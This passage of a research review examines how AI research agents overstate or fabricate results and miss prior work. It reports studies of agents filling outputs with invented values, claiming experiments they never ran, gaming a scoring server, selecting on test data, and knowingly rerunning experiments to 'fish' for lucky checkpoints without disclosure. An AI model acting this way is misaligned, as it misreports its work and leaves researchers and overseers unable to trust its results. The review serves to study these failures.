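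Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in physics when they asked agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 published papers for *PRBench*. In several tasks, the agent's simulation crashed, ran too slowly or did not settle on an answer, and the agent then filled the output files with preset values or hand-fitted curves, although these instructions too had forbidden preset outputs. In one task, the agent wrote what looked like a full simulation of interacting quantum particles, but its plotting scripts did not use the simulation's results and instead drew exponential curves with decay rates the agent had typed in. Several of the resulting figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The output files met the format requirements, so the fabrication was hard to spot from them alone. Qiu and colleagues do not report how often agents fabricated results.

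This blind spot is probably small, because the AI judge in *Into the Unknown* could read the code and very rarely found hard-coded results. But the judge found false claims of completed work in about half the papers. An agent that describes an experiment it never ran has invented something even if it reports no number for it, and the study of individual numbers could not count such inventions.

In Fei and colleagues' audit, most runs of every system tested contained no invented results, but in 60.5% of all runs the report made claims that no code or log supported. They consider such claims more serious than an overstated conclusion, because the agent is reporting work it did not do. Counting these claims as fabrication raises the share of affected runs from a minority to a majority.

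Improvements in the models may also explain some of the difference between the two studies. The agents in *Into the Unknown* were about a year and a half newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models invent less evidence. But neither study tested the other's agents, so it is unclear how much of the difference this explains.

### Numbers invented during writing

Agents also invent results when no experiment has failed. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system in which an AI reviewer comments on each draft and a writing agent revises it. When the reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score improved. The developers told the agent not to invent data, but it still tended to do so unless they also gave it enough real results to write about.

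Agents can still make errors when they have the real results. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) gave agents the tables, figures and references from 51 published papers, the code where it was available, and a summary of about 460 words for each, and had them write the papers again from this material. On average, Claude Code's versions contained more than ten major contradictions of the original, and Codex's contained about three. These counts combine wrong values, fabricated results and incorrect descriptions of the method. Some of the contradictions are probably guesses at details that the short summaries left out.

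AI agents don't always invent numbers, though. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model outputs and all the code behind the two papers in their study, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results instead. They also supplied a script to reproduce every result.

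## How do weak results come to look strong?

A paper can mislead even if every number in it is real and correctly labelled. In the invented paper on struggle-weighted learning, the "new" method and the baseline were the same program. If the agent had trained the "new" method ten times and the baseline once, then reported the best of the ten, that score would be in the logs and would pass any check that traces numbers to files. But the "new" method would beat the baseline about 91% of the time, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest and ten of them are runs of the "new" method.

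An AI agent can make a weak result look strong by choosing which run, metric or data set to report after seeing the results, which is called post-hoc selection. It can also do so by picking an easy test, leaving out failed runs or drawing a broad conclusion from one small data set.

### What picking the best run adds

Training the same program again with a different random seed usually gives a slightly different score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best run will on average beat the mean by the standard deviation (a measure of the scores' spread) times a factor that depends on the number of runs.

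| Number of runs | Factor | Expected gain if the standard deviation is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

The best of ten equally good runs should therefore score about 0.77 points above their mean. A gain of that size could easily be the main result of a machine-learning paper.

Testing on several data sets reduces the overstatement from picking the best seed only if the agent can't pick separately for each one. Suppose it runs ten seeds on each of four data sets. If it reports the best seed for each, the average across the four is still 0.77 points too high. If it has to pick a single seed for all four, good and bad luck on different data sets partly cancel, and the expected overstatement falls to about 0.38 points.

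Picking the best of several scores overstates accuracy more when the test set is small. If a method is right 80% of the time, its score has a standard deviation of four percentage points on a test of 100 questions, but only 0.4 points on a test of 10,000. The best score from five such methods will be, on average, about 4.7 points above their true accuracy on the small test and 0.5 points above it on the large one, assuming that their errors are independent.

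The same thing happens with significance tests. At the usual 5% level, a test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of coming out significant. With 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would use 0.25%, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. But a reader can apply the correction only if the paper or the logs state how many tests the agent ran.

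Rerunning the winner on fresh seeds removes most of the luck from its score. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for reward formulas to train programs that learn by trial and error. The search scored each candidate on three seeds per task, then reran the top three from each of two search methods on ten fresh seeds per task. All three finalists from the more sophisticated method dropped, by 0.096 to 0.179, and the best of them fell from 0.707 to 0.587. The three finalists from plain random search all rose, by up to 0.108, and the best of them finished slightly ahead of the other method's best. Selection inflates scores on average, but a particular winner can still have been unlucky in its first runs.

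### Dropped failures and unfair comparisons

Leaving out failed runs can distort a result far more than picking a lucky seed. If a method reaches 80% accuracy in seven runs and collapses to 10% in the other three, its mean is 59%. An agent that treats the three collapses as technical faults and drops them can report 80%, and readers won't learn that the method failed in three of ten runs.

Some failed runs are technical faults, so the rule for counting failures needs to be set before the results are known. A sample protocol in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) fixes in advance how failures count towards the score and forbids dropping failed seeds. It also freezes the baseline's settings before the search begins and keeps the final test results sealed until the agent has committed to one candidate.

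An agent can also explain a real improvement wrongly. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents try to invent better machine-learning methods, limits the size of the model an agent can submit. When the researchers removed the limit, average performance did not consistently improve, but some agents raised their scores by submitting a bigger model instead of a better method. A paper that credited the method for such a gain would be wrong about the cause.

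### Four tests of two research systems

An ordinary paper makes it hard to tell why an agent made choices like these. The agent may have picked an easy data set only because it is popular, and it may have scored well because the underlying model had seen the answers in training. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, avoided both problems by inventing a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require an even number of squares and a red shape in fourth place. Because the researchers generated the data, they controlled its difficulty and knew the best score an honest method could expect.

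They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2. Both used their default models, except that the AI Scientist-v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code in place of a retired Claude model.

To test benchmark selection, the researchers made 20 data sets of increasing difficulty. They gave each a random five-letter name and shuffled the list for every run. They also showed the system a best previous score for each data set, with higher scores for the easier ones. The system had to choose four data sets before it ran any experiments.

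Agent Laboratory chose data sets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it picked the first four on the list. The chance of picking those four at random is 1 in 4,845. The list was in random order, so this habit did not favour easy data sets.

The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy data sets. Only 350 of its 1,000 research plans named any data sets, but in those plans 47.1% of the selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers withheld the previous scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. The system chose before it had any results of its own, so this was not post-hoc selection. Choosing easy data may not have helped it beat earlier work either, because a high previous score leaves little room for improvement. But a method tested mainly on easy data will tend to show high accuracy, and readers won't learn how well it works on hard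 cases.

To test for data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the method too early, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped label, so it should score about 80% or 70%. A method could score well above that on the full test data only if it had also learned the wrong labels.

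Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times and found no training on test data, but some runs did not use the full supplied dataset. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71% after using only part of the data. The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four runs. In those runs and one other, it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. Generated data need not contain any flipped labels, which would explain the near-perfect scores. The system's papers did not always disclose the replacement.

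The summary published with a later talk, Kasirzadeh (2025), *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, lists peeking at test data among the systems' faults, but the experiments found none. The experiments could have missed small amounts, because leakage is detectable only when it pushes a score above the ceiling. About a third of Agent Laboratory's runs scored close to 50%, no better than guessing, so a little leakage would not have stood out.

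To test for metric misuse, the researchers needed two metrics with equal claims to be the right one, so they invented both. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) gives more weight to rows that contain more kinds of shape:

SWA = Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and rᵢ is 1 if the method labels the row correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) uses the number of different colours instead. The researchers then flipped 30% of the test labels on rows with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA, or on rows with all four colours, which lowers CWA more. For a simple baseline, the two metrics then differed by three to five points. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one.

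Neither system regularly reported only the more flattering metric in its 40 runs. Agent Laboratory responded mainly to the order of the metrics in its instructions. When SWA came first, it reported SWA alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which SWA was designed to be the lower score. When CWA came first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only SWA, the more flattering one, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 it reported neither, using others such as training loss instead. Luo and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and found no sign of deliberate misuse. But a reader who had only the system's paper could not tell whether it chose a metric arbitrarily or because the metric made the result look better.

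The clearest failure was post-hoc selection. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to judge which is best. Good practice is to make that choice with validation data, which researchers set aside for comparing versions, and to use the test data once at the end. The researchers took five versions from each of 20 projects, arranged so that the same version had the best training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, which gave that version the worst one. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choice as before.

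| Version the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

In 200 trials with the test scores reversed, the AI Scientist-v2 chose the version with the worst training and validation results about half the time.

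This shows that test scores strongly influence the choice, but not how much they inflate a typical paper's results. Real versions seldom have such contradictory scores, and a person might also suspect a problem with the version that did well only in validation. Even so, once a test score has helped to choose the winner, it is no longer a fair estimate of how the winner will do on new data. Much of the problem is that the harnesses showed the judging model the test results, which developers could fix without a better model.

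An agent can game a test without seeing the labels if it can keep checking its score. In an Anthropic project on automated alignment research, agents had no access to the labels but could submit predictions to a remote server and get a score back, and they found ways to game that score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents got around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, they rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

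### Agents that went fishing

Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025 whose harnesses supplied the test scores. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that newer agents searched for lucky scores on their own in early results from InnovationEval. This evaluation, by the research group Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can independently make a discovery as useful as one in a recent human-written paper.

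The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper. Each had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

Fable 5 and Sol both had trouble making progress and began to repeat nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (getting a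 high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task), but they leave open how intentional it was.

Fable 5's method turned out not to improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%.

The agents also oversold their originality. In their write-ups, they wrote at length about mechanisms that had little effect and barely acknowledged existing methods, even though their reasoning showed they had drawn on them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did something similar. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but never mentioned SDPO. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its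 main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score.

InnovationEval shows that current models can knowingly select lucky results, and that a careful reader of the write-up could miss it. It covers only one task and a handful of agents, so it can't show how common this is.

### From one result to a general claim

An agent that tests a method on one data set and then writes in its abstract that the method "improves recommendation" is making a claim about data it never tried. Running more seeds would not support that claim, because it only measures how much the score varies on the same data.

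Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured a related habit. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, covering 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- applied to a whole category without a number or limit, as in "parental warmth is protective"
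- used the present tense, which suggests that the finding holds beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

One study found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

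Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary, the number of summaries with such a conclusion was 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 for Claude 2, an older model. The differences between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts were not statistically significant.

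Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies mostly backfired. DeepSeek's generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the error may have made it more likely, but they did not test this.

They also compared three of the models with medical experts who had summarised the same 100 articles. The models' odds of including a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts were writing for other doctors, so people who write press releases might generalise more than they did.

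Peters and Chin-Yee use a strict definition of overgeneralisation. Changing "coffee did not cause more extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not cause more extra heartbeats" counts, though many readers would accept it. They measured how far a summary departed from its source, not whether the broader claim was true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Those models were also summarising other people's work, whereas a research agent summarises its own. But an agent condenses findings in a similar way when it turns a results table into an abstract, and the words that limit a finding are easy to cut.

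### Agents that report null results

Not every agent tries to turn a weak result into a success. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest body of evidence, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and shared their code and data. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Of the 62 agents in the laboratory that started the project, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before their studies came out.

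One agent checked its own submission after the editor of a journal run by agents had warned of flaws in others. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and it withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Smaller projects have produced similar reports. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that repaired a faulty pipeline, reprocessed every record and withdrew an earlier claim, keeping the old records so that others could check the change. *NeuriCo*'s developers list honest reporting of null results among the strengths of their system, which ran 180 times on more than 60 machine-learning ideas. These are the developers' own assessments, but they are consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' study, in which some agents dropped their more marketable claims.

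Researchers who report a null result can still misinterpret it. Maier reports that 68% of 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant difference as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a new method scores 0.3 points higher than the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.5 to 1.1. The data are compatible with no effect but also with a gain of a full point, so an accurate conclusion would be "we found no clear difference" rather than "the method has no effect".

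AI systems can also exaggerate negative findings. Some agents in Ahmad and Schmidgall's study plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions, even though most of the studies in the community did not support their own hypotheses. A low rate of supported hypotheses is therefore only modest evidence that agents avoid overstating their results.

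### What in the task might explain the difference

Weak results probably come to look strong partly because agents gain from positive ones. In InnovationEval, an agent failed if it did not beat the baseline, and it had plenty of computing time to try again. Ahmad and Schmidgall's agents came to earn as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, and other agents then cited the negative results just as often. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a separate community of agents, Research City, which gives credit when a proposal wins funding, before anyone knows the experiment's result. Research City's papers include negative results and a failed prediction, but they have not had outside review.

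*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues for such rules on economic grounds. Agents can write up a dead end at almost no cost, but a laboratory that paid to discover it gains nothing by sharing it unless somebody offers a reward. Without a reward, agents may also choose safe, incremental work over risky ideas.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two of the studies. On *Into the Unknown*, where the instructions explicitly required honest reporting, the judge found no misleading comparisons or conclusions in its 15 papers. On InnovationEval, where it had a score to beat, it searched for lucky runs and did not disclose them. The same model can evidently behave well in one setting and badly in another, but the reviewers differed as well as the tasks. Epoch AI's researchers read the transcripts looking for inflated results, while the judge in *Into the Unknown* used fixed criteria,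 few of which concerned selective reporting.

Numerical targets can't fully explain overclaiming. Fei and colleagues found overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 runs, but only 240 of the 800 had a target score to beat. Even if all 240 overclaimed, at least 69% of the open-ended runs did too. The agents in those open-ended runs may still have treated a positive finding as the expected outcome, since each task described a puzzle that a published paper had already solved. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same question and change only the credit they receive for a null result.

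## Why do AI systems miss prior work?

AI systems miss prior work mostly because their searches don't find the right paper. A model that is given the earlier paper usually recognises the overlap. Many systems also treat a search that finds nothing as proof that an idea is new, when the search may have used the wrong words.

The same models can be very good at finding forgotten papers. In 2025, for example, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten mathematical problems that a well-known website listed as open. Models can do this and still miss prior work because finding one paper is much easier than showing that no such paper exists.

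### How a novelty check works

One of the more thorough novelty checks belongs to a system that Chenglei Si and colleagues built in 2024 to write research proposals. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes search queries for Semantic Scholar, based on the proposal. It sees the results of each round before writing the next query, and stops after ten rounds or 100 papers.
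2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most relevant.
3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten. If one of them is substantially the same, the system discards the proposal.

This check discards only about 1% of proposals. Either nearly all of them are new or the check misses many that aren't, which could happen at any of its steps.

Search results depend on the wording of the query. A search for a coined name such as "struggle-weighted learning" is unlikely to find papers that use the established term. More queries help only if they use different wording. Some systems also run very few queries, and one from 2024 stopped after three.

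Searching widely has its own problems. In one of the runs that Fei and colleagues audited, an agent doing a literature review collected 8,729 records with 15 broad queries. More than half had no abstract, so the agent screened them by title, and it opened only a few papers in full.

Abstracts are often not enough. A technique that takes up half a page of a paper's methods section may not appear in the abstract, and the full text may be behind a paywall. The agent estimating the carbon footprint of argan oil found a paper on exactly that subject but couldn't get past the paywall, so it used the paper only as evidence that such a study existed.

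AI systems can also miss recent work, because a model may recognise an older idea from its training data but depends entirely on search for anything newer. In a deliberate test described in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper proved that the method's progress follows a curve of a certain shape if the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. GPT-5 Pro correctly extended the proof to steps up to 1.5/L, but the paper's second version had already reached 1.75/L, the best possible limit. The paper was too new to be in the training data, and the model did not search the web. Bubeck knew about the second version, but an agent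 working alone could easily have reported 1.5/L as a new result.

The last step of the check concludes that an idea is new because none of the ten papers matches it. That conclusion depends on the quality of the search, and sometimes the system didn't search at all. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) found in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently refused to run the web searches they requested and typically claimed that it had run them.

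### One method under two names

One proposal that Si and colleagues showcased, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to tell when a language model is unsure of its answer. An expert in Gupta and Pruthi's study matched it, component by component, to "Generating with Confidence", a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues.

The method samples several answers to the same question from a model and measures how similar they are. The more closely the answers agree in meaning, the more confident the model probably is. Lin and colleagues store the similarities in a weighted adjacency matrix, a table with one number for each pair of answers. The proposal's "resonance graph", a network in which each link between two answers has a weight, contains the same information.

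A search for "resonance graph" would be very unlikely to return Lin and colleagues' paper. A search for "uncertainty quantification" would match its title, but it would also match many other papers, and this one would have to rank in the top ten. A query that describes what the method does, such as "estimate uncertainty from the similarity of sampled answers", would have the best chance of finding it.

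The proposal passed the novelty check. The human experts in Si and colleagues' study also missed its source, but they were rating proposals for qualities such as novelty and feasibility and were not looking for sources. Lin and colleagues later confirmed the match.

Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. A more innocent explanation is that a model asked for something new can produce a new name more easily than a new method. Their results are consistent with both explanations, and the effect on anyone who relies on the search is the same.

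### How many AI-written proposals copy earlier work

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four were published showcase examples from that system, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume that each document was copied and to look for the source.

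They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to check every score of 4 or 5.

Twelve of the 50 documents had a confirmed score of 4 or 5 (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 38%). The share rises to 36% if it includes cases in which the earlier authors could not be reached. The experts considered only two documents completely original. The confirmed cases included three of the AI Scientist's ten papers and two of the four showcases.

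Some experts who are told to presume copying will see it where it isn't. In four cases, the earlier paper's authors lowered the score by at least two points, and the 24% figure accounts for this. But the experts also had limited time and probably missed some sources. They didn't examine any human-written proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show that AI systems copy more than people do.

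In Si and colleagues' own study, experts rated the AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. This is compatible with Gupta and Pruthi's result, because a proposal can seem highly original to experts until they search for a source and find one.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested where the automated check fails. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 published papers, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

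| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models were good at comparing two documents but much worse at identifying copies when they had to find the original first. If they compare equally well in both cases, the search must have found the original for about 58% of the copies with Claude (51.3/88.8) and 77% with GPT-4o (68.5/89.0).

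The test was easier than real life because each copy had a single source, but OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. All 480 documents were copies, so the test could not measure false alarms. The models date from 2024.

### Papers that agents find and misuse

A paper can also go wrong after a successful search. Fei and colleagues separate these failures, which need different fixes:

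- Not finding the paper ("shallow search"): the agent stops searching too early and leaves large parts of the important literature unread.
- Finding it and not using it ("retrieval-to-action gap"): the agent has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it to the design of the experiment.
- Citing it for something it does not say ("citation decorrelation"): the source shares keywords with the claim but does not support it.
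- Inventing it ("hallucinated evidence"): the agent makes up a reference, or uses data whose origin nobody can trace.

Agents found relevant work but failed to use it in 33.9% of the 800 runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 was studying China's role in international trade and found the paper the task was based on. It called the paper's method "a well-defined, replicable design". That method used an index of how far a country specialises in certain exports, but the agent instead measured China's share of the value added in two industries. It still got full marks on the task because its conclusion happened to point in the same direction as the paper's.

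In that case, the agent needed a reason to go back to its notes when it designed the experiment, or to explain why it had chosen something else, and better search would not have given it one.

In 19.0% of runs, agents cited real sources for claims that those sources do not support. One agent was writing about the boundary between the Earth's core and mantle, where seismic waves lose energy unusually quickly. It argued that the rock's composition caused this and cited a study that attributed the effect to temperature. The study and its numbers are real, and it is on the right topic. A program that only checks whether references exist would have accepted it, so somebody has to read the source to catch this kind of error.

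Invented references are easier to catch, and some systems now seem to avoid them. When Romanov and colleagues asked seven agents to find papers on a topic in heart research, five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented none. But 27 of the 60 papers that Qwen3.7-Plus cited did not exist, and neither did 20 of the 69 that GLM-5.2 cited. Another 31 of Qwen's references were to real papers but had the wrong authors, year or journal, which left only two that were entirely correct.

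An agent that stops inventing references may make more of the subtler errors, such as citing real papers that don't support its claims. In Fei and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 mini had invented or untraceable evidence in 61 of its 100 runs and citations that didn't support its claims in four. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 17 and 26. One likely reason is that an agent can misrepresent real papers only if it cites them.

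### How much of the literature agents find

Benchmarks of literature search usually start from a list of papers that experts consider relevant and measure recall, the share of the list that the agent finds. The results for systems from 2025 and the first half of 2026 are mostly poor.

Romanov and colleagues tested how many of the 19 papers behind a table in a 2006 review AI agents could find. The table shows how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein, and one of the researchers had co-written the review. Each agent had five attempts. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of the papers, GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, a specialised literature-search agent, found 29.5%. Opus's results varied widely between attempts, from 37% to 74%.

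The task may have made the agents look worse than they are. They could list only about 20 papers, so each relevant paper they listed from outside the review left one fewer place for a paper in it. Many of the sources were from the 1980s, and 37% of the real papers the agents cited were closed or behind paywalls. The results also come from only one table on one topic.

But these details can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 did so much worse when it had to find the papers itself. It correctly reported 37.1% of the measurements and experimental conditions, compared with 95.7% when the researchers supplied the papers and a detailed prompt.

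*TaxoBench* (2026) covered more topics and found worse results. The best agent in its main test, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited. In a later test, three newer agents found at most 25.1%, mainly because they listed more papers, many of them irrelevant.

*INSPIRE* (September 2026) comes closest to what a research agent has to do. It contains 476 open problems in computer science, each taken from a paper that later made progress on it. The agent sees the problem but not the solution, and must find earlier work that would help solve it. The correct answers are papers that the later paper built on and cited, and the agent can only use work from at least three months before that paper appeared.

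The best agent scored 0.284 on nDCG@10, which looks at the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant papers near the top. A perfect list scores 1. If a problem had just one relevant paper, ranking it in position k would score 1/log₂(k + 1), so ranking it tenth would score 0.289, slightly more than the best agent's score. Most real problems have several relevant papers, so this is only a rough guide to how low 0.284 is.

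*INSPIRE* also distinguishes between papers that never came up in the search, papers that came up but the agent dropped, and papers that it kept but ranked too low. Agents were better at finding one relevant paper than at putting together a broad set. If an idea combines parts of several earlier papers, an agent that finds only one of them may think the rest of the idea is new.

Some benchmarks test less directly whether AI systems miss prior work. In *SciNet* (2026), agents had to find the most novel or most disruptive papers in a field. The best recall in the first 50 results was 1.47% for novelty and 4.71% for disruption. These recall figures are very low, partly because a paper's importance is hard to judge, and an agent can know the relevant literature without being able to judge which papers are important.

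Low recall on tests based on citation lists exaggerates how much important work an agent has missed. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) shows that people systematically cite papers for reasons other than their topic, and an agent should not lose points for failing to guess those reasons. This is less of a problem for Romanov and colleagues' test, where every paper on the list had supplied a measurement.

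In the same study, a system that reads a whole paper, follows its references, and then follows the references of those papers had roughly ten times the recall of a keyword search. Following references also avoids the vocabulary problem, since a citation connects two papers whatever words they use. But the agent needs a suitable paper to start from, and if it has given a known idea a new name, it may start in the wrong part of the literature.

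All the systems named in these tests are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current agents may well do better.

### How often agents go beyond known techniques

Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI systems' research ideas are seldom new, at least in machine learning and software engineering, which makes the weakness of novelty checks matter more.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a better model. Each model tried each task three times, and the researchers kept the best attempt, for a total of 252 solutions. AI judges considered only three of them (1.2%) novel. The rest mainly adapted or combined established techniques.

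The tasks rewarded only performance, so an agent had no reason to try something new if a standard technique worked. Using a standard technique is usually good engineering. The 1.2% figure therefore shows how agents behave when they are scored only on performance, and they might be more original if asked to be. The judges could also have mistaken standard techniques for new ones, or new ones for standard, for the same reasons that novelty checks do.

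Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, avoided asking a judge whether a method was novel. They collected 327 published entries for six machine-learning tasks and broke each method down into modules. A method for classifying images might have one module for the pretrained network, one for altering the training images, one for the loss function and one for combining predictions. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ:

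d(a, h) = Σᵥ 1[aᵥ ≠ hᵥ]

Here aᵥ and hᵥ are the design choices for module v in the agent's method and in a human method, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ. If the agent changes only the loss function of a published method, the distance is 1.

Nearly half of the agents' methods were at distance 0 from a published method, and over 70% were at distance 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8% fell within the range of human designs, but methods within that range could still include new components. A method with a newly invented loss function, for example, counted as within the range because "loss function" was an existing module. Only a method with a different overall structure fell outside.

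The study also has no human comparison. The researchers built the modules from human methods, so those methods fit by design, and it is unclear how many new human papers would not fit. Small changes to known methods are common in human research too.

The agents had internet access but made limited use of outside knowledge. Giving them the published papers and code helped only somewhat. The average ranking improved for four of the six agents, stayed the same for one and got worse for one. So when agents reproduce a published design, they may often rely on what they learned in training instead of looking it up. If so, they could use a method without knowing whom to cite.

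An agent can also use a lot of computing to reach a result that is already in textbooks. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 mini had to find out whether the boundaries between crystal grains help separate electric charges. It simulated 900 cases but never calculated the quantity that would have answered the question. Instead, it concluded that a strong enough electric field moves charges faster than diffusion does, which is standard physics.

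### The Erdős problems

The best evidence that AI systems can find prior work comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, but some of the problems marked this way were solved decades ago.

In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to several of these problems, and social media posts presented them as new. Bubeck and colleagues, including OpenAI researchers, published an account in November. In its chapter on literature search, which is separate from the chapter on new results, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found existing solutions by other people to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

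Bubeck and colleagues say that GPT-5 can search by concept instead of by wording, and so find work that another discipline describes in different terms. To connect a "resonance graph" to a weighted adjacency matrix, a novelty check would need this ability.

Google DeepMind had a similar experience when it tried its research agent, Aletheia, on 700 of the problems listed as open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the project settled 13 of them, eight by finding an existing solution and five with apparently new ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports four new solutions, but by either count the project found more existing solutions than new ones.

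In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, some of which already had solutions. Its proof for Problem 397 was correct, but the problem had already appeared on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search limited to research papers could easily have missed an exam question.

Outside mathematics, *NeuriCo* also rates its agents as strong at literature synthesis, but that is a different skill from finding every relevant paper. An agent can write an excellent summary of 20 papers and still miss the one that makes its own idea redundant, and the summary won't show the omission.

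### Why an empty search proves so little

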